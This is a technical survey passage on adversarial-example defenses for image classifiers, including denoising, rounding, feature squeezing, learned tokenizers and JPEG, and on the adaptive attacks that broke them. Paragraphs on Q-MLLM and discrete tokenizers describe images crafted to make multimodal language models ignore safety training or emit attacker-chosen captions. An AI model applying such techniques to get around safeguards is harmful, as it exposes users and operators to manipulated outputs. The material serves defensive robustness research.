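Iterative FGSM takes small steps until the label changes. DeepFool, L-BFGS and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) search for the smallest possible perturbation, and JSMA changes the most influential pixels one after another. Because the pixel replacements are random, Prakash and colleagues also classified ten cleaned versions of each image and took the most common label.

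| Attack | No defense | Wavelets alone | Replacement alone, vote of ten | Both, single run | Both, vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| FGSM | 20.0% | 40.6% | 79.7% | 79.9% | 81.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 14.1% | 31.2% | 82.4% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| DeepFool | 26.3% | 61.1% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| JSMA | 25.5% | 89.1% | 95.7% | 91.5% | 97.0% |
| L-BFGS | 12.1% | 67.2% | 90.3% | 88.0% | 91.6% |
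| C&W | 4.8% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 92.7% | 98.0% |

Replacing pixels accounted for most of the defense's benefit against FGSM and its iterative version. Against C&W, wavelet denoising alone restored 95.4% of labels, more than a single run of the full defense. Larger perturbations were harder to undo, and single-run accuracy fell from 79.9% to 61.5% when the root-mean-square change under FGSM rose from 0.05 to 0.12 of the pixel range.

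Increasing the number of replacements, K, improved accuracy only up to a point. In a separate run of the full defense, accuracy under C&W was 89.4% with K = 10, 93.1% with K = 100, 86.8% with K = 1,000 and 69.7% with K = 10,000. Accuracy on clean images fell from 98.4% to 80.3% as K rose from 10 to 10,000.

The choice of replacement value mattered more. Averaged over the six attacks, the full defense reached 87.5% when it copied a random neighbor, 72.3% when it used the neighborhood mean and 64.4% when it used the minimum. Wavelets alone average about 64% in the table above, so inserting the minimum seems to have added nothing, plausibly because the darkest value within ten pixels often leaves a noticeable dot, while a random neighbor's value fits its surroundings.

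### Why so few replacements could matter

Overwriting 100 pixels removes about 0.1% of the perturbation. Niu and colleagues gained little accuracy even by deleting most of a perturbation, so removal is unlikely to explain pixel deflection's effect. Pixel deflection also adds a few strong random changes across the attacked image, because a value copied from ten pixels away can differ from the original by much more than the attacker's budget.

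Random changes could restore the label if the attacked image was only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the classifier's label changes. An attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation stops there. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, write this as follows, where C(x) is the label of x, δ* is the smallest perturbation that changes it, and μ is slightly above zero:

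C(x + (1 − μ)δ*) = C(x)

Their defense attacks the adversarial example a second time, following the gradient away from its current label until the label changes. Across three image datasets and seven untargeted attacks made without knowledge of the defense, this restored the original label in at least 91% of cases. A detector must first pick out the adversarial examples, because the defense would cause clean images to be mislabeled.

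Morimoto and colleagues use a gradient to move an image back to the correct class, while pixel deflection relies on random changes. If the boundary were flat, random noise would push an image deeper into the wrong class about as often as out of it, and a majority vote would keep the wrong label. The explanation therefore also requires the region with the wrong label to be narrow.

In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) moved away from CIFAR-10 images in 1,000 random directions and recorded where the predicted label changed. From a typical C&W example with no safety margin, a short move in nearly every direction led back to the original class.

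Clean images tolerate the same noise because they are usually much farther from the boundary in random directions. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that where the boundary curves little, classifiers with high-dimensional inputs withstand random noise even if a tiny adversarial perturbation fools them. If the boundary is flat, a random change in d dimensions moves the image toward it by only about 1/√d of the change's length. A color image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 dimensions, so the fraction is about 1/518.

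He and colleagues also tested a defense that relies on this difference. It adds slight random noise to 100 copies of an image and takes a majority vote over their labels. The vote restored the correct label for 95% of minimal C&W examples on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. They then built examples with a margin by optimizing each perturbation to fool the classifier at 20 points at once: the image itself and 19 randomly shifted versions. The defense's accuracy fell to 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation grew by only 37%, from 0.82 to 1.13 on the 0-to-255 scale. An attacker can therefore beat a defense that depends on attacks stopping early by making the perturbation slightly larger.

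Against FGSM, which doesn't stop at the boundary, the vote got only 16% right on either dataset. This fits the boundary explanation but makes the 79.9% that Prakash and colleagues reported under FGSM harder to explain. The two tests used different images, networks and types of noise, and any of these may account for the gap.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) found much less protection when they retested pixel deflection in *FENCEBOX*, as one of fifteen defenses. They ran targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images and an Inception-v3 classifier. They describe only the replacement step of pixel deflection, without the map or wavelets. With the defense, the classifier's accuracy was 96% on clean images and 89% under L-BFGS, but 30% under iterative FGSM and 11% under C&W. A single run of the original defense, on the same type of classifier, had scored 89.7% under untargeted iterative FGSM and 93.9%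 under untargeted C&W.

Qiu and colleagues also ran PGD on the classifier alone until the perturbation reached the limit, which took the image well past the boundary. Accuracy was 0% with pixel deflection and 1% with another defense that changes only a small part of the image, by cutting out a few small boxes. Accuracy was at least 62% with each of the other thirteen defenses, which alter most or all of the image.

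The boundary explanation accounts for the contrast between L-BFGS and PGD but not for the low figure under C&W, which also looks for small perturbations. Qiu and colleagues ran C&W with coarse optimization steps, which may have overshot the boundary.

### The attack that defeated pixel deflection

The non-differentiability of Prakash and colleagues' denoiser offers almost no protection in practice. They knew that attackers could differentiate through a denoiser, and they presented this property as an advantage. But once the random choices are fixed, copying a pixel is a linear operation with a simple derivative. Even an attacker who treats the whole replacement step as the identity is wrong about only 100 pixels.

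Athalye and Carlini attacked the code that Prakash and colleagues had released, using BPDA, which replaces the denoiser with a differentiable function when computing gradients. They combined it with PGD, an attack that Prakash and colleagues had left out on the grounds that it scaled poorly to large images. With a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, accuracy fell to 0%. This budget was stricter than the original because no pixel could change by more than 0.016 of its range, whereas the root-mean-square change in the original tests was mostly between 0.02 and 0.05.

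In a targeted version, the attack succeeded 97% of the time, even though Athalye and Carlini counted a success only if the target label appeared in at least nine of ten random runs. Qiu and colleagues' own BPDA attack reduced accuracy to 13% after 10 rounds and 4% after 50.

Replacing more pixels doesn't solve the problem. Glass blur, another of the fifteen defenses in *FENCEBOX*, blurs the image slightly and then swaps pixels throughout it with neighbors up to four positions away. Its accuracy under PGD that didn't account for the defense was 70%, compared with 0% for pixel deflection. However, its accuracy on clean images was only 83%, and 50 rounds of BPDA reduced accuracy to 6%.

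In *微細粒度な画像防御の探究* (roughly, "exploring fine-grained image defense"), presented at a Japanese computing convention in 2025, 項, 張 and 櫻井 reported that pixel deflection partly mitigates attacks, depending on the number of replacements, the size of the neighborhood and the image. Highly textured images benefited more than simple ones. This makes sense because in a smooth area a neighbor's value is nearly the same as the one it replaces. Their findings concern how to tune the method and don't affect the result of the BPDA attack.

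### Mean, Gaussian, median and non-local means filters

Smoothing filters recompute every pixel in the image. A mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of a small window around it, and a Gaussian filter uses a weighted average that gives nearer pixels more influence. A median filter sorts the values in the window and takes the middle one.

Suppose an attacker has raised the center of this 3 × 3 window from about 121 to 250:

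| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 122 | 119 |
| 121 | 250 | 123 |
| 118 | 120 | 122 |

In order, the nine values in the window are 118, 119, 120, 120, 121, 122, 122, 123 and 250, where 250 is the altered center pixel. A median filter replaces it with 121, which removes the change. A mean filter replaces it with 135, and the altered pixel also raises the averages of the eight neighboring windows. A common Gaussian filter, with weights of 4 for the center, 2 for each side and 1 for each corner, replaces it with 153.

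The ranking reverses for a faint perturbation that covers every pixel. If an attacker adds and subtracts 8 in a checkerboard pattern across a flat area with a value of 120, a window centered on a raised pixel holds five values of 128 and four of 112. Its median is 128, so the median filter leaves the pattern unchanged. The mean is 120.9, and the Gaussian filter returns exactly 120. Mean and Gaussian filters therefore work better against perturbations that alternate from pixel to pixel, but they also blur edges, which a median filter mostly preserves.

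Non-local means compares the small patch around a pixel with patches in a larger area and averages the similar ones, giving the most similar patches the most weight. In a picture of a brick wall, it can average the corner of one brick with the corners of others, which reduces noise without blurring the edges. The method assumes that the noise averages out to zero across similar patches.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tested median and non-local means filters against attacks that did not account for the filters, using 100 images per attack. One version of C&W changes as few pixels as possible. On CIFAR-10, it changed about 2% of them, by up to two-thirds of their range. Without a filter, the classifier got none of these images right. It got 85% to 88% right with a 2 × 2 median filter, depending on the target label, but only 11% with non-local means. A strongly altered pixel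 probably makes its patch so unusual that non-local means finds few similar patches to average it with.

When C&W minimized the ℓ2 distance instead and spread small changes over most of the image, accuracy was 83% to 88% with either filter. FGSM again left a larger perturbation, and accuracy was 38% with the median filter and 27% with non-local means. On the full set of clean images, the median filter lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 89.3%, and non-local means lowered it to 91.2%.

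None of these filters stops a perturbation that changes neighboring pixels together, just as averaging didn't in the four-pixel example. Mean and Gaussian filters are also weighted sums, so an attacker can run PGD through them without a stand-in. Xu and colleagues advised against using a single filter of this kind as a defense. They proposed comparing the classifier's outputs before and after several kinds of processing and rejecting an image if the outputs differ too much.

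In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018), Sharma and Chen got past that detector without taking its filters into account. They raised κ, the C&W setting that controls how far the wrong label must lead the others. The detector for CIFAR-10 combined a median filter, non-local means and rounding. Raising κ from 10, the value in the original tests, to 50 increased the success rate of untargeted attacks against it from 32% to 96%, and the average ℓ2 change from 0.27 to 1.42. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already taken the filters into account, building examples that received the same wrong label with and without the processing.

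A more recent defense averages features inside the network, because filtering pixels discards information. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shifts the input image by small amounts, computes the network's internal features for each shifted copy, realigns them and averages them. At best, this recovered 68.1% of the classification accuracy lost to an attack. Shifting and averaging both have usable derivatives, so an attacker who knows about the defense can include them in the gradient.

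## Rounding values to a few levels

Rounding treats each pixel value on its own, without looking at its neighbors. It moves the value to the nearest of a few allowed levels, so a change too small to reach the next level disappears. An ordinary image file has 256 levels, or 8 bits, per color value. To reduce a value x between 0 and 1 to i bits, Xu and colleagues multiply it by 2ⁱ − 1, round to a whole number and divide by 2ⁱ − 1 again:

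g(x) = round(x · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

Three bits give eight levels, 1/7 apart on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 36 apart on the 0-to-255 scale. A value of 120 out of 255 is 0.471. Multiplying by 7 gives 3.29, which rounds to 3, so the output is 3/7, or about 109 out of 255.

### How much of a perturbation survives

Rounding removes an attacker's changes to some pixels and enlarges them in others. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can raise a pixel from 120 to 128. This crosses the rounding boundary at 127.5, so the output jumps from 109 to 146. A pixel that starts at 115 can only reach 123, so its output stays at 109.

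Suppose the pixel values of an image spread evenly over the whole range. An upward push of 8/255 carries a value over one of the seven boundaries if the value starts less than 8/255 below it, which holds for 7 × 8/255 of them, or about 22%. Each of these values jumps by 1/7, so the average shift is 7 × 8/255 × 1/7 = 8/255, exactly what it would be without rounding. Downward pushes work the same way, and so do other bit depths:

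| Bits | Distance between levels (0-to-255 scale) | Share of values that can cross | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 3.1% | 8 |
| 2 | 85 | 9.4% | 8 |
| 3 | 36.4 | 22.0% | 8 |
| 4 | 17 | 47.1% | 8 |

A linear classifier multiplies these shifts by its weights and adds them up. Over the many thousands of values in a photograph, the jumps roughly average out, and the score falls about as far as it would without a denoiser. Averaging neighbors, by contrast, made the four-pixel classifier less sensitive. Attackers don't need to know about the rounding, because raising a value never lowers its rounded output. Their best attack on a linear score is still to push every value in the harmful direction as far as the budget allows, the same attack they would use without rounding.

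Rounding removes more of a perturbation when most values lie far from any boundary. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and rounding to one bit leaves a single boundary at 0.5. Xu and colleagues point out that a change of 0.3 can't move a value across that boundary if it starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. Rounding therefore removes almost the whole perturbation and barely alters the digit.

### Digits and photographs

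Real networks aren't linear, so the argument needs checking. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy with and without rounding on 100 images per attack, using attacks designed without taking the defense into account. The C&W attacks below target the class numbered one above the correct one. The "clean" row shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Attack | MNIST, none | MNIST, 1 bit | CIFAR-10, none | CIFAR-10, 4 bits | ImageNet, none | ImageNet, 4 bits |
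|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.3% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 69.7% | 68.0% |
| FGSM | 54% | 92% | 15% | 21% | 1% | 5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 9% | 87% | 8% | 29% | 0% | 4% |
| C&W, smallest maximum change | 0% | 100% | 0% | 69% | 0% | 66% |
| C&W, smallest ℓ2 change | 0% | 83% | 0% | 84% | 10% | 84% |
| C&W, fewest pixels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 38% |

The two FGSM rows match the prediction well. On MNIST, rounding undid most of a perturbation of 0.3. On ImageNet, iterative FGSM changed each value by at most about 1/255. Rounding to 16 levels should cancel about 94% of these changes if the values are evenly spread, yet accuracy rose only from 0% to 4%. Rounding enlarged the few remaining changes to 17/255, and these lowered accuracy nearly as much as the original perturbation did.

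In the C&W rows, rounding works much better on photographs, probably for the same reason that pixel deflection did well against this attack. C&W's minimal perturbations leave images close to the decision boundary, where random changes can restore the label. Rounding to 4 bits moves values by about 5 steps on average (root mean square), roughly ten times as much as the ℓ2 version of C&W did on ImageNet. Distance from the boundary can't fully explain the results, however. FGSM examples on ImageNet had lower average confidence in their wrong label than the C&W examples did, but their perturbations were more than four times as large, and rounding restored only 5% of them.

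The version of the C&W attack that changes the fewest pixels can alter each of them by up to the full range of pixel values, which is enough to cross any boundary between rounding levels.

*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also finds that rounding defenses work only on datasets such as MNIST, and attributes this partly to the classifier. A normally trained network behaves erratically close to natural images, and rounding applies the same simple rule to every pixel. Such a rule is unlikely to both keep the labels correct and make them constant throughout the neighborhood of each image.

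### Attacks that account for rounding

*Adversarial Example Defenses* attacked rounding a year before BPDA was introduced. The attack ran a C&W-style optimizer on the classifier without the rounding step. After every optimizer step, it rounded the current image and checked whether the classifier still misclassified it. It repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful example closest to the original image.

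On MNIST, the attack succeeded on at least 99% of images at every bit depth. With 3 to 7 bits, the average ℓ2 change was 1.33 to 1.44, within a few percent of the 1.38 needed without rounding. With 1 bit, it rose to 3.86. That is enough to move about 60 of the 784 pixels by half their range, so the attack exceeds the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 per pixel.

On CIFAR-10, rounding to 3 bits raised the average change from 0.214 to 0.945. But the attack had no gradient through the rounding step, so it could find images that survived rounding only by chance. A later result in the same paper, on rounding combined with a median filter, suggests that much smaller changes were possible. Even a change of 0.945, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, is only a little over 4/255 per value.

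An attack that uses BPDA does not rely on luck. Athalye and colleagues used it against bit-depth reduction on ImageNet, replacing the rounding step with the identity when computing gradients. Bit-depth reduction was one of five input transformations that another team had tested as defenses. Accuracy with the strongest of the five defenses fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation that team had considered.

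### Feature squeezing as a detector

Xu and colleagues advised against relying on either rounding or smoothing filters alone. Using only the pixel values 0.49 and 0.51, an attacker could build an image that looks plain gray to a person but that 1-bit rounding turns into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. Their detector, feature squeezing, relies on a clean image getting nearly the same prediction before and after processing, while an adversarial example should lose its false label.

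The classifier's output is a list of probabilities, one per class. The system adds up the absolute differences between the two lists:

score = ‖f(x) − f(g(x))‖₁

The score runs from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for complete certainty in two different classes. Suppose the classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 on the original, and 0.2 and 0.8 on the rounded copy. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The system computes one score for each of several denoisers ("squeezers"), takes the highest, and rejects the image if that exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold from clean images alone, so that at most 5% of them would exceed it, and then tested it on other images:

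| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit rounding, median | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit rounding, median, non-local means | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit rounding, median, non-local means | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The detection threshold depends on the dataset. Squeezing hardly affects predictions on clean digits, so even a tiny disagreement between the predictions before and after squeezing is suspicious. For photographs, the threshold has to allow large disagreements. With 1-bit rounding alone on CIFAR-10, the threshold had to be 1.9997, and the detector caught 1.3% of attacks.

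The combined detector also performs well below its average against the simplest attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught only 21% of successful FGSM examples and 55% of iterative FGSM examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that the larger perturbations of these attacks survive squeezing. The detector also raises false alarms. At the ImageNet rate, it would reject about 83 of every 1,000 ordinary photographs. When Xu and colleagues changed the CIFAR-10 threshold so that the detector rejected only 1.3% of clean images, detection dropped to 62%.

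The attack in *Adversarial Example Defenses* searched for images that keep the same wrong label with and without squeezing. It ran the classifier on the original and the median-filtered copy together and followed the gradients of both. The rounded copy contributed no gradient, but the attack included it when checking the score. The attack succeeded on every image. The average ℓ2 change was 4.76 on MNIST, about 23% more than against rounding alone, and 0.601 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 adversarial examples had an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 of the clean images.

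An image that passes this detector will nearly always fool the classifier after rounding too. The attack on the combined system therefore found smaller perturbations against 3-bit rounding than the attack on rounding alone did, so 0.945 overstates the protection.

Xu and colleagues replied with tests on MNIST. That attack was designed for a threshold of 0.3076 from an early version of their work. With the final threshold of 0.0029 and a different classifier, the untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images, and the two targeted versions on 44% and 24%. The perturbations were often large enough to make the digit unrecognizable. When Xu and colleagues clipped every change to 0.3, the success rates fell to 1% or less. Clipping a finished perturbation is a weak test, because an attacker limited to changes of 0.3 would apply that limit during the search. Still, the result is consistent with the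 arithmetic of rounding nearly black-and-white pixels.

They also chose the 1-bit filter's cutoff at random around 0.5, which cut the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimized against three cutoffs at once (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) raised it to about 47%.

Sharma and Chen, who beat the CIFAR-10 detector by setting C&W to produce more confident wrong labels, did the same on MNIST. Their untargeted success rate rose from 0% at the original confidence setting of 10 to 87% at 40. EAD, a variant of C&W that also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels, reached 80% at a setting of only 20. None of these attacks used knowledge of the detector, so its 98% detection rate had depended on weak attack settings. But the successful MNIST examples needed large changes. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.83 for C&W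 at 40 and 0.92 for EAD at 20, far above 0.3. On CIFAR-10, iterative FGSM fooled the detector on every image with a maximum change of 0.07, or about 18/255.

### Thermometer encoding

Rounding gives the classifier a coarser number in place of each pixel value. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, gave it a row of zeros and ones instead. With l levels, entry k of the row is

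τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds 0.1 through 0.6. As the value rises, the ones fill in from the left, like the liquid in a thermometer. A perturbation of at most 8/255 can raise 0.66 only to 0.69, which doesn't change the code, but it can raise 0.68 past 0.7 and change the seventh digit to 1. The network has to be trained on encoded images, so an operator can't just put the encoder in front of an existing classifier.

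The design follows from an older explanation of adversarial examples, which holds that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so thousands of tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. When the first layer has one weight per pixel, raising a pixel by 0.03 always changes the layer's sum by 0.03 times that weight, whatever the pixel's starting value. Encoding the pixel as ten entries gives it ten weights, so the response can be any staircase, such as one that is flat from 0.2 to 0.8 with a steep step at either end. Buckman and colleagues hoped that training would flatten the response to the changes an attacker would make.

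Ordinary gradient steps don't work on zeros and ones, so they built their own attack for the encoded inputs and also used it for adversarial training. Against the strongest white-box attack they knew of, they reported raising the best accuracy to date from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST and from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10.

Athalye and colleagues already saw a warning sign in the original evaluation. Adversarial examples computed on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack did, although an attacker with full access should never do worse. They applied BPDA with a ramp in place of each step in the backward pass:

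τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

BPDA's smooth substitute for the encoding has a slope of 1 for every threshold the value has already passed, so the gradient no longer vanishes. On CIFAR-10, thermometer encoding without adversarial training kept 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 under Buckman and colleagues' attack. Under BPDA, accuracy was 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full one, no better than an ordinary network. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on plain pixels kept 47% under the same budget, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training only against the weaker attack, which didn't teach the network to resist a better one.

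### Learned codebooks

More recent systems round in a space that a network has learned. An encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors h₁ to h_T, and a quantizer replaces each with the nearest entry of a fixed list, the codebook e₁ to e_K:

qᵢ = the k that minimizes ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖₂

The resulting indices are called tokens. A decoder can rebuild an image from them, or a language model can use them directly as input. Most of these tokenizers were built for compression or image generation, but quantization cancels small changes as pixel rounding does, provided that hᵢ stays nearest to the same code. A small change in pixels can still move hᵢ to a different code, because the budget limits only the change to the pixels and the design doesn't prevent the encoder from amplifying it.

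*Q-MLLM* (2025) uses a codebook quantizer to protect language models that accept images from pictures designed to make them ignore their safety training. It attributes the protection to the quantizer blocking the gradient between the image and the model's output, and cites attack runs in which the loss stopped improving. Blocking the gradient is gradient masking, which usually stalls the loss, so this evidence doesn't show that no harmful images exist.

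Quantization did not protect other tokenizers from attacks that worked around the gradient. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) describes two such attacks. The first bypasses the quantizer and pushes the vectors hᵢ as far as possible from their clean positions, which requires neither labels nor the codebook. The second attacks the whole classifier and treats the quantizer as the identity in the backward pass, as BPDA does. Under the second attack, the accuracy of a classifier based on the tokenizer UniTok fell from 99.2% to 0% on ImageNette at a budget of 2/255. A classifier based on another tokenizer, TiTok, fell from 93.6% to 2.6% at the same budget, and to 0% at 4/255. The team could also make a language model produce a caption of the attacker's choice, without access to that model, by altering an image so that its tokens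 matched those of another picture.

Neural audio codecs use a series of codebooks, each quantizing the error left by the previous one. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) tests them using a closer approximation of quantization than the identity function. The attack replaces the nearest code with an average of all the codes, weighted toward nearer ones, so the gradient reflects which codes are nearby.

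Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, examined what the quantizer contributes by attacking four tokenizers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images, with a budget of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. When a decoder rebuilt the image before classification, as in any denoiser's arrangement f(g(x)), an attack through the whole pipeline lowered the AUC from at least 0.847 to at most 0.013 on every tokenizer.

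Two label-free attacks each changed about 99% of the tokens of MedITok, a medical tokenizer, but they differed in how far they moved the vectors. The first stopped pushing a vector once its token had changed, and the AUC of a classifier reading the quantized vectors directly fell from 0.919 to 0.868. The second kept pushing, moved the vectors about twice as far, and lowered the AUC to 0.239. Neighboring codes evidently have nearly the same effect on the classifier. A quantizer this fine passes on a large displacement almost unchanged, which would also explain why treating the quantizer as the identity function works so well for attackers.

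Retraining the encoder helps more than the quantizer does. Bhagwatkar and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder to keep hᵢ close to its original position under attack, and left the codebook and everything after it unchanged. With training perturbations of 8/255, UniTok's accuracy on ImageNette at an attack budget of 4/255 rose from 0% to 82.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 97.8%. On the full ImageNet, accuracy under attack reached 23.6%, and clean accuracy dropped from 67.3% to 58.3%. Loughzali and colleagues tested six defenses for medical tokenizers, including similar fine-tuning, added noise and retrained decoders. None fixed every failure, and several failed once the attack was adapted to them.

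## Compressing and rebuilding the image

Rounding pixel values does little for photographs, because values close to a rounding boundary jump to the next level. JPEG compression first describes the image as a sum of patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern. Most fine patterns in a photograph are so weak that they round to zero. Other denoisers discard more of the image and rebuild it from a random half of its pixels, from a library of clean patches, or with a trained network.

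### JPEG step by step

A JPEG encoder separates brightness from color and halves the resolution of the two color channels in each direction. It then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. The discrete cosine transform turns the 64 values in a block into 64 coefficients. One coefficient is proportional to the block's average value, and each of the others measures how strongly the block contains a particular wave pattern, from coarse to fine. The encoder divides each coefficient c by an entry q from a fixed table and rounds the result. The decoder multiplies by q again and inverts the transform, so each coefficient becomes

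ĉ = q · round(c / q)

If the coefficient c is 50 and the quantization step q is 16, c/q is 3.125, which rounds to 3, so the output is 3 × 16 = 48. If an attacker adds 5 to the coefficient, 55/16 still rounds to 3 and the output stays at 48. If the attacker adds 7 instead, 57/16 rounds to 4 and the output becomes 64.

In the standard table for brightness, q is 16 for the average and 99 for the finest pattern, because people hardly notice when fine detail is missing. These entries apply at quality 50. Quality 25 doubles them and quality 75 halves them.

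The large entries in JPEG's quantization table give it an advantage over pixel rounding. If the coefficient for the finest pattern is near zero, it has to change by about 50 before it rounds to a different level. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker who devotes a whole block to that pattern can change the coefficient by about 53, which is barely enough. But raising all 64 pixels by 8 changes the coefficient for the block's average by 64, or four levels. JPEG therefore removes fine patterns much better than coarse ones, and Niu and colleagues found that the coarse part of a perturbation can fool a classifier by itself.

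Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, calculated how large the quantization step q must be to absorb a perturbation. No coefficient can change by more than 8 times the pixel budget, so they set q to 16 times the budget. For a budget of 1/255, q is 16, but for 8/255 it is 128, which is larger than any entry in the standard brightness table at quality 50. The calculation holds only for coefficients that start exactly on a quantization level. Their table, designed for a budget of about 1/255, uses 16 for coarse patterns and 50 for the rest. They chose it by a search that allowed accuracy on clean images to fall by at most 1%.

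### Total variation minimization and image quilting

*Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared JPEG at quality 75 with bit-depth reduction, random cropping, and two methods that rebuild the image.

Total variation minimization drops each pixel value with probability 0.5 and looks for the simplest image that fits the rest. If M is 1 for the values it keeps and 0 for those it drops, the output is the image z that minimizes

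‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

The first term penalizes differences from the pixels the method kept. The total variation, TV, adds up the differences between neighboring rows and between neighboring columns, and λ, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.03, controls how much weight smoothness gets. Along a single row, the values 120, 128, 120, 128 have a total variation of 24, and replacing all four with 124 reduces it to zero. A rise from 50 to 200 adds 150 to the total variation whether it happens at once or gradually, so the method can remove small fluctuations without blurring a strong edge.

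Image quilting replaces the whole image with patches from other images. Guo and colleagues built a library of one million 5 × 5 patches from ImageNet training images. For each part of the input, the algorithm randomly picks one of the ten most similar patches in the library, then cuts overlapping patches along paths that hide the seams. Every pixel in the output comes from an image that the attacker never touched, but the attacker still influences which patches the algorithm picks.

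The team attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet with four untargeted attacks, none of which took the denoisers into account. They measured each perturbation relative to the image, as ‖x − x′‖₂ / ‖x‖₂. Without retraining, total variation minimization and quilting restored the correct label for 30–40% of images. Averaging predictions over 30 random crops restored it for 40–60%, but the classifier had already seen random crops in training. So Guo and colleagues also trained classifiers on images processed by each denoiser. At a relative perturbation of 0.06, these systems had the following accuracies:

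| Attack | Quilting, attack on the ordinary classifier | Quilting, attack on the retrained classifier | Total variation, attack on the retrained classifier | Cropping, attack on the retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 69.7% | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| FGSM | 65.5% | 39.6% | 31.4% | 49.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 65.6% | 33.2% | 41.0% | 43.9% |
| DeepFool | 65.2% | 34.5% | 44.7% | 44.9% |
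| C&W | 64.1% | 30.5% | 48.4% | 41.1% |

With quilting, the classifier lost almost no accuracy when the attacker targeted a different network. Accuracy fell to roughly half when the attacker had access to the retrained classifier but not to the quilting step. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction gave weak protection in that setting.

Guo and colleagues concluded that a strong denoiser should be both random and non-differentiable, like total variation minimization and quilting. But these properties only make the gradient harder to compute. Athalye and colleagues defeated cropping by averaging gradients over random draws (EOT), and JPEG compression by treating it as the identity function in the backward pass (BPDA). For total variation minimization and quilting, they combined both techniques. At a relative perturbation of 0.01, a sixth of the size used in the table, the strongest defenses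 had kept over 60% accuracy against attackers unaware of the defense. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. It assumed full knowledge of the quilting process, so quilting may hold up better against an attacker without the exact details.

### Differentiating through JPEG

An attacker can do better than treat the whole of JPEG as the identity. Apart from rounding, the steps are simple operations with usable derivatives, so only rounding needs a stand-in. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced it with

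round(x) + (x − round(x))³

This differs from true rounding by at most 0.125, and its slope is 3(x − round(x))². In the earlier example, the slope is 0.05 at c = 50 and 0.57 at c = 55. The gradient is therefore larger for coefficients close to a jump.

*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) perturbs personal photographs to stop people from making deepfakes with them. It treats the rounding step as the identity function, which gave every pixel a nonzero gradient.

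Shin and Song tested their attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 classifier. JPEG alone lowered clean accuracy from 70.7% to 66.3% at quality 75 and to 60.2% at quality 25. Under ten steps of untargeted iterative FGSM with a budget of 3/255, accuracy depended on which versions of the system the attacker had used to compute the gradient:

| Gradient computed on | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
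|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| All four versions together | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

An attack computed for one quality level works badly at others, but attacking all four levels together largely removes the protection a defender would get from keeping the level secret. In a targeted test at 7/255, the combined attack raised the success rate against quality 25 from 0.1% to 69.1%.

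*Differentiable JPEG* (2024) found that earlier differentiable approximations of JPEG, including Shin and Song's, were inaccurate at low quality settings because they left out some of the rounding and clipping in real JPEG. Adding these steps brought the output closer to that of a standard encoder and also produced strong attacks. Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos note in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* that almost every web application uses JPEG, so a perturbation that can't survive compression has few practical uses.

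### Learned codecs

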